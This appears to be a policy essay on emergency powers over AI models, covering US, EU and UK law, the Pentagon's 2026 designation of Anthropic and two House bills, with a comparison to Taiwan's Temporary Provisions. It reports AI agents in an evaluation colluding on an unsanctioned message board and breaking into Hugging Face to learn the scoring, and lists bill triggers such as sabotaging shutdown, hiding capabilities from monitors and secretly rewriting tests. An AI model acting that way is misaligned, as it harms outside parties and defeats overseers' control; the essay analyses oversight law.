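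President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 relied on Title VII of the Act to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The order had no expiry date and ended only because President Trump disagreed with it and revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation did not affect Title VII, so a later president could bring the reporting back without asking Congress.

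The Act itself has always had a sunset clause. In 1953 Congress let four of the original seven titles expire. Those four had allowed the government to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer and property loans. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

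The 1953 expiry was a success for sunset clauses, because it removed some of the Defense Production Act's most drastic powers in the year the Korean War ended. The recent renewals are less impressive. In November 2025 Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and a month later it used the annual defence bill to extend it to 30 September. A single sentence in a government funding law set the current expiry date of 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

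A member of Congress who wanted the Defense Production Act to lapse would therefore have had to vote against funding the government. The Act lapsed in late 2025 during a government shutdown, probably because a spending bill stalled rather than because Congress made a decision about the Act.

A few sections have no expiry date, including those on foreign investment review and voluntary agreements between companies. The rules on voluntary agreements give competitors some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate at the government's request.

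A pending bill, which a House committee approved 41–0, would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit may be weaker than it looks, since the president can declare a national emergency alone and dozens are already in force.

Presidents have used the Act for purposes far from the Korean War, including deliveries of baby formula. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the Trump administration's spending from a $1 billion fund under the Act. In October 2026 officials announced $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York, alongside a Republican congressman in a close race. They also announced up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. The president had justified such spending by determining that natural gas and the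 electricity grid were essential to national defence. Congress had intended the money for energy projects, and paying a company is much less intrusive than giving it orders. But if "national defense" covers household electricity supply, the phrase would do little to limit an order to an AI company.

### An order to supply or retrain a model

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to back down, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). If it refused, he would invoke the Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk.

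Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legality of such an order depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product on new terms. The Act arguably favours the government here, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone, and that the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply.

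An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would look much more like a demand for a new product. It might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts treat training decisions as editorial choices. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so there is little precedent for either demand.

The threat alone could also sway a company. Disobeying an order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and ask a court to intervene within days. A sunset clause does little against such pressure, since an official can apply it at any time while the power is in force.

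Both possible demands would have given the government more access to a model, but the Act is poorly suited to stopping a model. A president might try to do so by allocating a data centre's computing capacity to someone else. However, to control distribution on the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A court might also doubt that a law about production covers an order to stop producing.

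### Export controls, with and without an emergency

The export-control emergency of 2001 now has very little to do with AI, though it sounds highly relevant. President George W. Bush declared it on 17 August 2001, when the Export Administration Act of 1979 was about to expire. It rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions with a foreign interest during a declared emergency. Trump renewed it for another year in August 2026, in a message that the U.S. House of Representatives printed as *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026).

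The emergency continued after Congress passed the permanent Export Control Reform Act of 2018 because that law left three sections of the 1979 act in place. These sections impose sanctions for breaking multilateral export controls and for spreading missile technology or chemical and biological weapons. The Federal Register's *Notice of August 13, 2024* explains that the president carries them out under the emergency powers act, which requires a declared emergency.

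The 2018 law authorises the controls on advanced AI chips, so they would continue if a president let the 2001 emergency lapse. The weapons sanctions would need a new legal basis. The 2018 law has no expiry date and lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It also exempts these decisions from the usual public consultation and from most of the ordinary rules on court review. The need for speed is a reasonable justification, since a company could ship the goods while officials were still consulting, but the exemptions also apply to controls that stay in place for years.

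The US government can apply export controls to AI models as well as chips. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a government export-control directive on 12 June 2026 barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. That same month, the administration considered mandatory testing of new models before release but chose a voluntary system. It therefore had no general power to keep an unsafe model off the market, although it could cut off most of the world's population from a model at once.

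Two newer emergencies are more relevant to AI than the one from 2001. The first, from May 2019, concerns foreign threats to the supply chain for information and communications technology, and the government can use it to block purchases of foreign hardware or software. The second, from August 2023, restricts American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. Trump renewed them in the Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* and *Notice of August 3, 2026*, respectively. Both depend on a foreign interest, so neither would be a natural basis for stopping an American company from offering its own model to Americans.

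### The designation of Anthropic

By the time Hegseth's deadline expired, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Lawfare reported that it instead chose a supply-chain-risk designation and a government-wide ban on Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March 2026 under section 4713 of the federal procurement code, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

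Section 4713 lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's purchases to protect national security. The agency must normally notify the company and give it 30 days to respond, but the head can act first if there is an "urgent national security interest". This works much like an emergency power, because an official who determines that a danger exists can skip the usual procedure. MeriTalk reported that the designation barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Anthropic could still sell Claude to other customers.

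The designation has no end date, though the agency head who made it must review it every year. The power to make such designations expires at the end of 2033 unless Congress extends it. A company has 60 days after being notified of its exclusion to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Anthropic did so on 9 March, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

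Anthropic also sued in California over the wider ban and a parallel designation under another procurement law. A judge there blocked the government's actions on 26 or 27 March while the case continued, and ruled for Anthropic in August. The ruling, *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair procedure. The court noted that right after these actions the department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic, writing "we are very close here". The department was also discussing the use of Mythos. The earlier threat of a Defense Production Act order also suggested that the government wanted the company's technology, because such an order would have treated the company as essential to national security.

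The Washington court took a different view of the section 4713 designation and on 8 April refused to suspend it. It acknowledged difficult questions, including what counts as urgent, but gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, The Next Web reported, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

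The rulings concern different designations, so one does not cancel the other. The government has a good argument that an army should not depend on a supplier it distrusts. But it could have ended the contract in the ordinary way, and the record in California makes it hard to believe that fear of sabotage was its main motive. If the designation had expired after a few months, the department would have had to justify it again while it was discussing Anthropic's newest model.

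### Wartime control of communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president power over networks. Congress extended it to wire communications in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States, the government can close any "facility or station for wire communication" or take it over and compensate the owner.

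This power could cover the cables that connect a data centre to its users. It is less clear whether it covers the data centre itself. The law's definition of wire communication includes facilities "incidental" to transmission, but an AI data centre mainly computes. Cutting a model's connections would stop most people from using it, but the developer could still run it inside the building.

The power over wires ends no later than six months after the war or threat of war ends. The section lets Congress set an earlier date by a resolution of both houses, but the Supreme Court held that kind of resolution unconstitutional in 1983. The six months start only when the threat is over, and the section does not name anyone other than the president to decide when that is. Chiang Kai-shek was in much the same position under the Temporary Provisions after 1960.

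A separate part of section 706 covers radio stations and other transmitters, and is easier to invoke. After proclaiming a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", the president can suspend the radio rules for as long as the president sees fit.

### The European Union's two powers

The European Union can restrict a general-purpose AI model without declaring a crisis. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

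The power is broad. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction and does not require a vote by the European Parliament. The developer has a right to be heard first, normally with at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. These protections are useful to the company, but none of them ends a restriction by default.

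The EU's Digital Services Act has a crisis mechanism with a time limit. Article 36 applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in a large part of the EU. The Commission can then require very large online platforms and search engines to assess whether their services are adding to the threat, and to take measures against it. It can act only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. The measures can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the board recommends it. The text is unclear on whether the Commission can extend them more than once.

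This mechanism would be of limited use against a dangerous model. It applies to an AI service only if the Commission has designated that service as a very large platform or search engine, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company also chooses the specific measures itself. The EU therefore put a time limit on this weaker power but not on its power to take a model off the market.

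### The United Kingdom's 30-day regulations

Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the broadest of these powers and has the shortest time limits. An emergency under the Act can be a threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of a communications system, so a severe AI-assisted cyberattack could qualify. Emergency regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property and banning specified activities. Ministers could probably use them to close a data centre or make a company withdraw a model from British users. They could do little more than block access to a model that runs abroad.

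The government must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or too weak. The regulations cannot ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence with a prison sentence of more than three months. A fine or a short sentence might not deter a very large company.

Under section 27, the government must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them, and if Parliament is not sitting it has to be recalled. Approved regulations still end after 30 days, and each new set needs Parliament's approval by the same seven-day deadline. A government with a large majority would probably win these votes, though it would have to defend the measures in public every month. An American export control or an EU restriction on a model can continue without such a vote.

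### Who starts each power and when it ends

| Power | Who starts it | What it could do to AI | When it ends | Who can renew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Titles I and VII | President | Put government orders first; collect information from developers | 11 December 2026 | Congress |
| Export-control emergency of 2001 | President | Very little, since it now supports weapons sanctions | After one year | President alone |
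| Export Control Reform Act 2018 | Commerce Department | Restrict exports of chips and foreign access to models | No end date | No renewal needed |
| Communications Act, section 706 (wires) | President, by proclaiming war or a threat of war | Close or take over networks | Six months after the war or threat ends | No renewal procedure; continues while the threat does |
| Communications Act, section 706 (radio) | President, by proclaiming an emergency | Suspend radio rules and close stations | When the president chooses | No renewal needed |
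| Procurement code, section 4713 | Head of an agency | Exclude a developer from government work | Designation: no end date; power: end of 2033 | Congress, for the power |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No end date | No renewal needed |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 36 | Commission, if national regulators recommend it | Make very large services reduce their part in a crisis | After three months at most | Commission, for up to three more months, if the regulators recommend it |
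| UK Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Government | Almost anything an act of Parliament could do | Seven days after reaching Parliament without approval; 30 days in any case | Government, by new regulations that Parliament must approve |

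## What emergency powers do AI bills propose?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

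By the end of July, the House of Representatives had two bills before it that would let a cabinet secretary order a company to suspend or shut down an AI model. Neither bill sets an expiry date for that power. The FRONTIER Act limits a first order to 45 days and a second to 90, but lets the same official renew the second without limit. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't limit how long an order can last.

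The break-in did not prompt the bills, though it probably won them more support. The text of Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is dated 13 July, so drafting had presumably begun before the attack became public. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, they spent seven weeks revising it in response to outside comments. They introduced the bill on 23 July, as the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The July version added the power to suspend a model, so the break-in may have influenced that part.

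Neither bill had become law by early December. LegiScan (2026) lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the full House. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will die, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

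### What the Commerce Secretary could stop

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covering internal use matters because companies run their strongest models themselves before releasing them. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a power limited to released models might not have covered them.

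The Secretary must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
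- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are high, but "imminent" raises them less than a reader might expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present even if nobody expects the harm for years. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend any model that might materially help someone build a biological weapon. A court might read the definition more narrowly, since otherwise "imminent" would mean almost nothing.

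An order can be much narrower than a shutdown. It can apply only to one group of users, one purpose or one way of getting access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers every modified version of the model and any later model whose training relies substantially on the original's outputs. This stops a company from evading an order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it. But developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, so one order could restrict a whole line of models.

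An order would have little effect on a model whose weights are already public, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a stranger who has downloaded a copy.

### Forty-five days, then ninety at a time

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of the risk. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary determines that there is no time. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The Secretary therefore could not keep a model suspended by repeatedly reissuing the same order, as Indian officials did with internet shutdowns.

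To keep the restriction going, the Secretary has to issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a full written finding that sets out the facts. If the company has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must first decide that case. A final order lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, by making a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal".

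If the company asks for a hearing on the last possible day and the Secretary always uses the longest available period, an order runs as follows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the case |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses; last day to issue a final order |
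| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses |
| 405 | The third renewal lapses, more than a year after the start |
| 15,705 | The 173rd renewal lapses, after 43 years |

An order would thus need about 173 renewals to last as long as Taiwan's Temporary Provisions. That is unrealistic for a single model, because no company is likely to want to run a 2026 model in 2069. A two-year suspension is more plausible because it would take only seven renewals. By then, the model would probably have lost most of its commercial value.

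Under these rules, an order ends if the Secretary does nothing. If the Secretary misses the deadline for a hearing decision, the provisional order still lapses on day 45, and the Secretary cannot issue a final order without that decision. The Temporary Provisions, by contrast, continued when nobody acted. A company can shorten a provisional order by asking for a hearing early. The Secretary has 30 days to decide, and the order lapses seven days after the decision, so a request on day 1 should end the provisional order by day 38, though the Secretary could still replace it with a final order.

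Renewal is the weakest part of the design. The Secretary issues the order and also decides whether the danger continues, much as American presidents renew their own national emergencies. The danger may also not fade. A model that could help someone make a weapon in January can still do so in April, so the Secretary could truthfully repeat the same finding every 90 days. Each order must state criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them, but the Secretary also writes the criteria.

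Even so, the Secretary would have to do more than a president, who can renew an emergency with two sentences of explanation. The Secretary would have to give written reasons with a factual basis four times a year, and the company could challenge each renewal in court.

### Hearings, courts and Congress

At a hearing, the Secretary must show the company the information behind the provisional order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. This is a useful protection, but the Secretary makes the final decision even if a separate officer conducts the hearing, and also chooses that officer.

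Courts cannot ordinarily review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, no court decides whether the Secretary had good grounds for it. A company could therefore lose more than six weeks of business to an unlawful order and never get a ruling on it.

The sponsors have a reasonable argument for the delay. A judge who suspended an order in its first week might put a dangerous model back into use before anyone had examined it properly. Forty-five days is also short for litigation. The appeals court in Washington took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

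The FRONTIER Act's exception for constitutional claims may be too narrow. It covers only claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. Anthropic won in California by showing retaliation for its speech. A company making the same claim against a provisional order might have to wait for a final order before a court would hear it.

After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must handle the case quickly. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a standard that usually favours the government. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

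The Secretary would have to send each order and renewal to four congressional committees within three days and report to them on the power twice a year, but Congress would not get a vote. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders and renewals, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional orders.

Section 8, which gives the Secretary the power to suspend models, has neither a sunset clause nor a review clause, although the bill requires regular reviews of other things. Officials must review the rules on companies' safety frameworks every year and, every two years, the thresholds that determine which models and companies the bill covers. Congress's audit office must report annually on the market for the private organisations that would check the largest developers.

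The bill would also take some emergency power away from the government. Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a company's use of a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. The company could ask a court to block any other order that rested substantially on that ground. But an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign policy or doubts about a military supplier, could probably still rely on the export and procurement powers that the government used against Anthropic in 2026.

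### An order with no end date

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Secretary, but only after something had gone wrong. The Secretary would have to determine, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one.
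2. Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm, so the others could include fairly minor events. For example, a coding agent that secretly rewrote a failing test to make its work pass might count as pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary could order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a shutdown in that case would probably be unlawful. But the bill lets the Secretary judge what is proportionate, at least until a court hears the case.

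The possible orders range from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to carry out these orders, which is the "kill switch" of the title. A company that received an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The fine for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day.

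The bill covers companies that offer others access to an AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A company that sold no access to its models would fall outside the bill, even if it ran dangerous models internally. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and so would help decide how widely the power applies. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can raise the thresholds but not lower them.

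An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no end date, and the Homeland Security Secretary has no explicit duty to lift it when the danger has passed. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused and the order continues. By contrast, an order under the FRONTIER Act lapses if the Commerce Secretary ignores a request for a hearing.

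The company can go to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. From the first day of an order, it can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but it must do so within 60 days. After that, the company could be under an order with no end date, no scheduled review and no procedure in the bill for challenging it. It might still ask the Secretary to lift the order and, if the Secretary refuses, sue under general administrative law. The bill does not mention that route, and a court might reject it as an attempt to avoid the deadline.

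If a system has resisted a shutdown instruction, nobody knows on the first day how long it will take to find out why, which is a practical reason not to fix an end date then. The Secretary might therefore need to extend an order, but that does not explain why an order should continue when nobody has decided to extend it.

### How the bills would have applied in July

The two bills would have treated the attack on Hugging Face quite differently. The FRONTIER Act's description of dangerous conduct covers agents that carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the Commerce Secretary would also have had to find a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at a platform for sharing models may have fallen far short of that. The Secretary could have argued that hundreds of agents that would attack one company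 together might do far more damage to a hospital or an electricity network. If "imminent" means only that the risk exists now, that argument might well have been enough.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the scale of the OpenAI incident would not have mattered, because a loss of control is a covered incident even if it causes no damage. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested at the time. The exclusion is sensible because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they might test less if each result could lead to a shutdown order.

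The government would have answered that the agents left the test when they attacked an outside company. That seems the better reading, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment had evidently stopped being controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would have had good reason to dispute the point. The bill therefore leaves the best-known case of 2026 open to argument, which is odd for a bill about losing control of AI.

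The bills also differ in who must report risks. A company covered by the AI Kill Switch Act would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. The FRONTIER Act would require only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside verifier. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act.

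### Two powers in a British model bill

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a model bill that the campaign group ControlAI wrote for the British Parliament. The bill would make it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop an AI system able to overpower or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It would also restrict work on what it calls precursor skills, such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons without meaningful human direction.

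The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if they reasonably believed that one of these skills had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to the UK's security. The direction could make a company stop an activity or stop using particular systems, even if the company had broken no rule. It could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it for up to six months at a time after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons.

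Parliament would not vote on these renewals, so the safeguard is weaker than the one in the Civil Contingencies Act, which requires Parliament to approve each new set of regulations. But the bill would require the Home Secretary to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, and neither American bill requires this as explicitly.

The six-month limit might not matter much, because the bill contains a second power with no such limit. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to anyone who seemed likely to break the law, if the activity created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice would last for whatever period it specified, with no maximum, and no one would have to renew it or explain it to Parliament.

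The two powers overlap substantially. Under the bill, a material improvement in a precursor skill creates a presumption of a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, which is part of the test for the crime of recklessness. A system whose hacking ability is approaching a dangerous level would probably justify either measure. A Home Secretary who wanted to avoid reporting to Parliament every six months could issue a ten-year suspension notice instead. A court might find ten years unreasonable, but the bill contains no appeal procedure, so a company would presumably need ordinary judicial review.

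### The proposed powers side by side

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | ControlAI: emergency direction | ControlAI: suspension notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Home Secretary | Home Secretary |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred | A dangerous skill that poses a material risk to national security | A past, current or likely breach, with a material risk of contributing to superintelligence |
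| Maximum length | 45 days, then 90 | None | 6 months | None |
| Renewal | By the same official, without limit, on a new finding | Not needed | By the same minister, without limit, with a statement to Parliament | Not needed if the first period is long enough |
| Court review | Ordinarily only after a final order | From the first day, if the company files within 60 days | No procedure in the bill | No procedure in the bill |
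| If the official does nothing | The order ends | The order continues | The direction ends | The notice continues until its own end date |
| Expiry date for the power | None | None | None | None |

### The expiry date that Congress's drafters removed

The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act contained an expiry date, but it applied to the draft's override of state AI laws. The override would have lasted three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The states would then have regained their authority unless Congress extended the limit.

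The July bill dropped the end date and permanently overrides a narrower set of state laws, those on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could apparently still create their own emergency powers, because an order to suspend a model is not a rule on any of these three subjects, and the provision making section 8 the only emergency power of its kind applies only to federal officials.

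The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the change. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* said that without a sunset clause the bill would be "permanently tying the hands of states". It also pointed out that the override would take effect immediately, while the federal system of private verifiers would take years to set up. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, likewise wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

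The emergency power attracted much less criticism. ARI credited the bill with letting the government halt a model's deployment, and objected mainly that companies would still make the first decision about releasing a risky model. In a statement collected by Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he noted that it still had flaws. Neither ARI nor any of the supporters in Trahan's release asked for an expiry date on the emergency power, though the office naturally chose favourable comments and these groups mostly want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model.

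## Does Taiwan's history justify expiry dates in AI law?

Taiwan's history only partly justifies expiry dates in AI law. It is good evidence that an emergency power with no expiry date can outlast the reason for it. It is weaker evidence that an expiry date would have helped, because the Temporary Provisions never had one and the delegates who would have voted on renewal owed their seats to the emergency. The experience of democracies is better evidence of whether expiry dates help.

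Nobody seems to have compared Taiwan's emergency powers with AI law. Several writers have argued for sunset clauses in AI law, but mostly to protect companies from outdated rules. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn that a hasty AI law could burden developers long after the technology has changed. They want such laws to expire unless there is evidence that they work, though they doubt that legislators have the patience for this. The International Center for Law & Economics also recommends sunset clauses and mandatory reviews for future AI regulations. Taiwan had a different problem, because its government kept powers over the public that it no longer needed. An order to suspend an AI model could raise both concerns.

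In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier argues that laws written for a particular crisis, such as a pandemic, often warrant a fixed end date. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, sees the bill as a lasting framework that Congress can amend as AI changes. King suggests changes to which models and companies it covers but does not ask for an expiry date.

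### How far the comparison holds

Under the two bills before Congress, a cabinet secretary would judge whether a model was dangerous enough to stop, just as Taiwan's president judged whether the rebellion was over. The danger would often be uncertain because it would depend on what the model might do next. American presidents already have similar freedom to declare national emergencies, a decision that a speaker on Lawfare's *Bob Bauer and Liza Goitein on Emergency Powers Reform* described as "pretty much within the near total discretion of the president".

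AI could also make an emergency harder to end. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the main limit on American emergency powers used to be that wars and crises ended. AI may constantly give foreign adversaries new ways to attack, which could justify permanent emergency powers. In Rozenshtein's example, a cyberattack on American infrastructure is over within 48 hours, but the surveillance systems the government set up in response keep running. This is a prediction, but it resembles Taiwan's situation from the late 1960s, when Beijing remained a threat and the emergency had no natural end.

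Secrecy is another similarity. Taiwan's security agencies controlled most of the information about Communist agents, and the evidence about a dangerous model would come largely from classified tests and confidential company reports. The American government has already been secretive about AI. According to the Center for American Progress, it reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models in August 2026 but declined to publish it. The Brennan Center described the government's reasons for restricting access to Anthropic's models that summer as "vaguely specified". Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might be dangerous. But legislators can't judge whether a power is still necessary if they don't know how officials have used it.

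The comparison is weaker for control of information. People now learn about the world partly by asking AI models, so an order to suspend one would cut off a source of information. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that restricting a model's release, or outsiders' access to it, would count in American law as a prior restraint, meaning the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. But people could still use a competing model or criticise the order in newspapers, whereas Taiwan's censors could suppress such criticism too.

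The biggest difference is that the United States and Britain have elected legislatures and working courts. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) calls such rule a hallmark of authoritarian regimes. Many constitutions let a head of state gain vast powers by declaring an emergency, whereas American presidents get most of their emergency powers from Congress, at least on paper. Legislatures can also take powers back. According to *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, support for sweeping action by governors eroded in many American states during COVID-19, and many state legislatures gained authority.

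Courts have recently overruled emergency measures too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers, as Diamond recounts. A judge whom Trump had appointed also blocked the use of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding the president's determination "simply untethered to facts". A Taiwanese judge in 1960 would probably not have written that about Chiang Kai-shek.

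An order over AI would also target a company that can afford good lawyers. In Taiwan, a military court sentenced the editor Lei Chen to ten years in prison, whereas Anthropic went to court within a week of the Pentagon's designation. But an order against one company can affect many people. The export-control directive of June 2026 cut off access to two models for every user who was not a US citizen, and few of those users could have afforded a lawsuit.

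A power over AI might be used too little rather than kept too long. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) points out that the FRONTIER Act would give the office in charge no money, and that only the outside verifiers of about five companies would have to refer a dangerous model to the Commerce Secretary, who could ignore the warning. Unlike the Garrison Command when it banned a magazine, an official who suspended a popular model would have to worry that customers and investors would complain at once, while nobody could be sure what harm the order had prevented.

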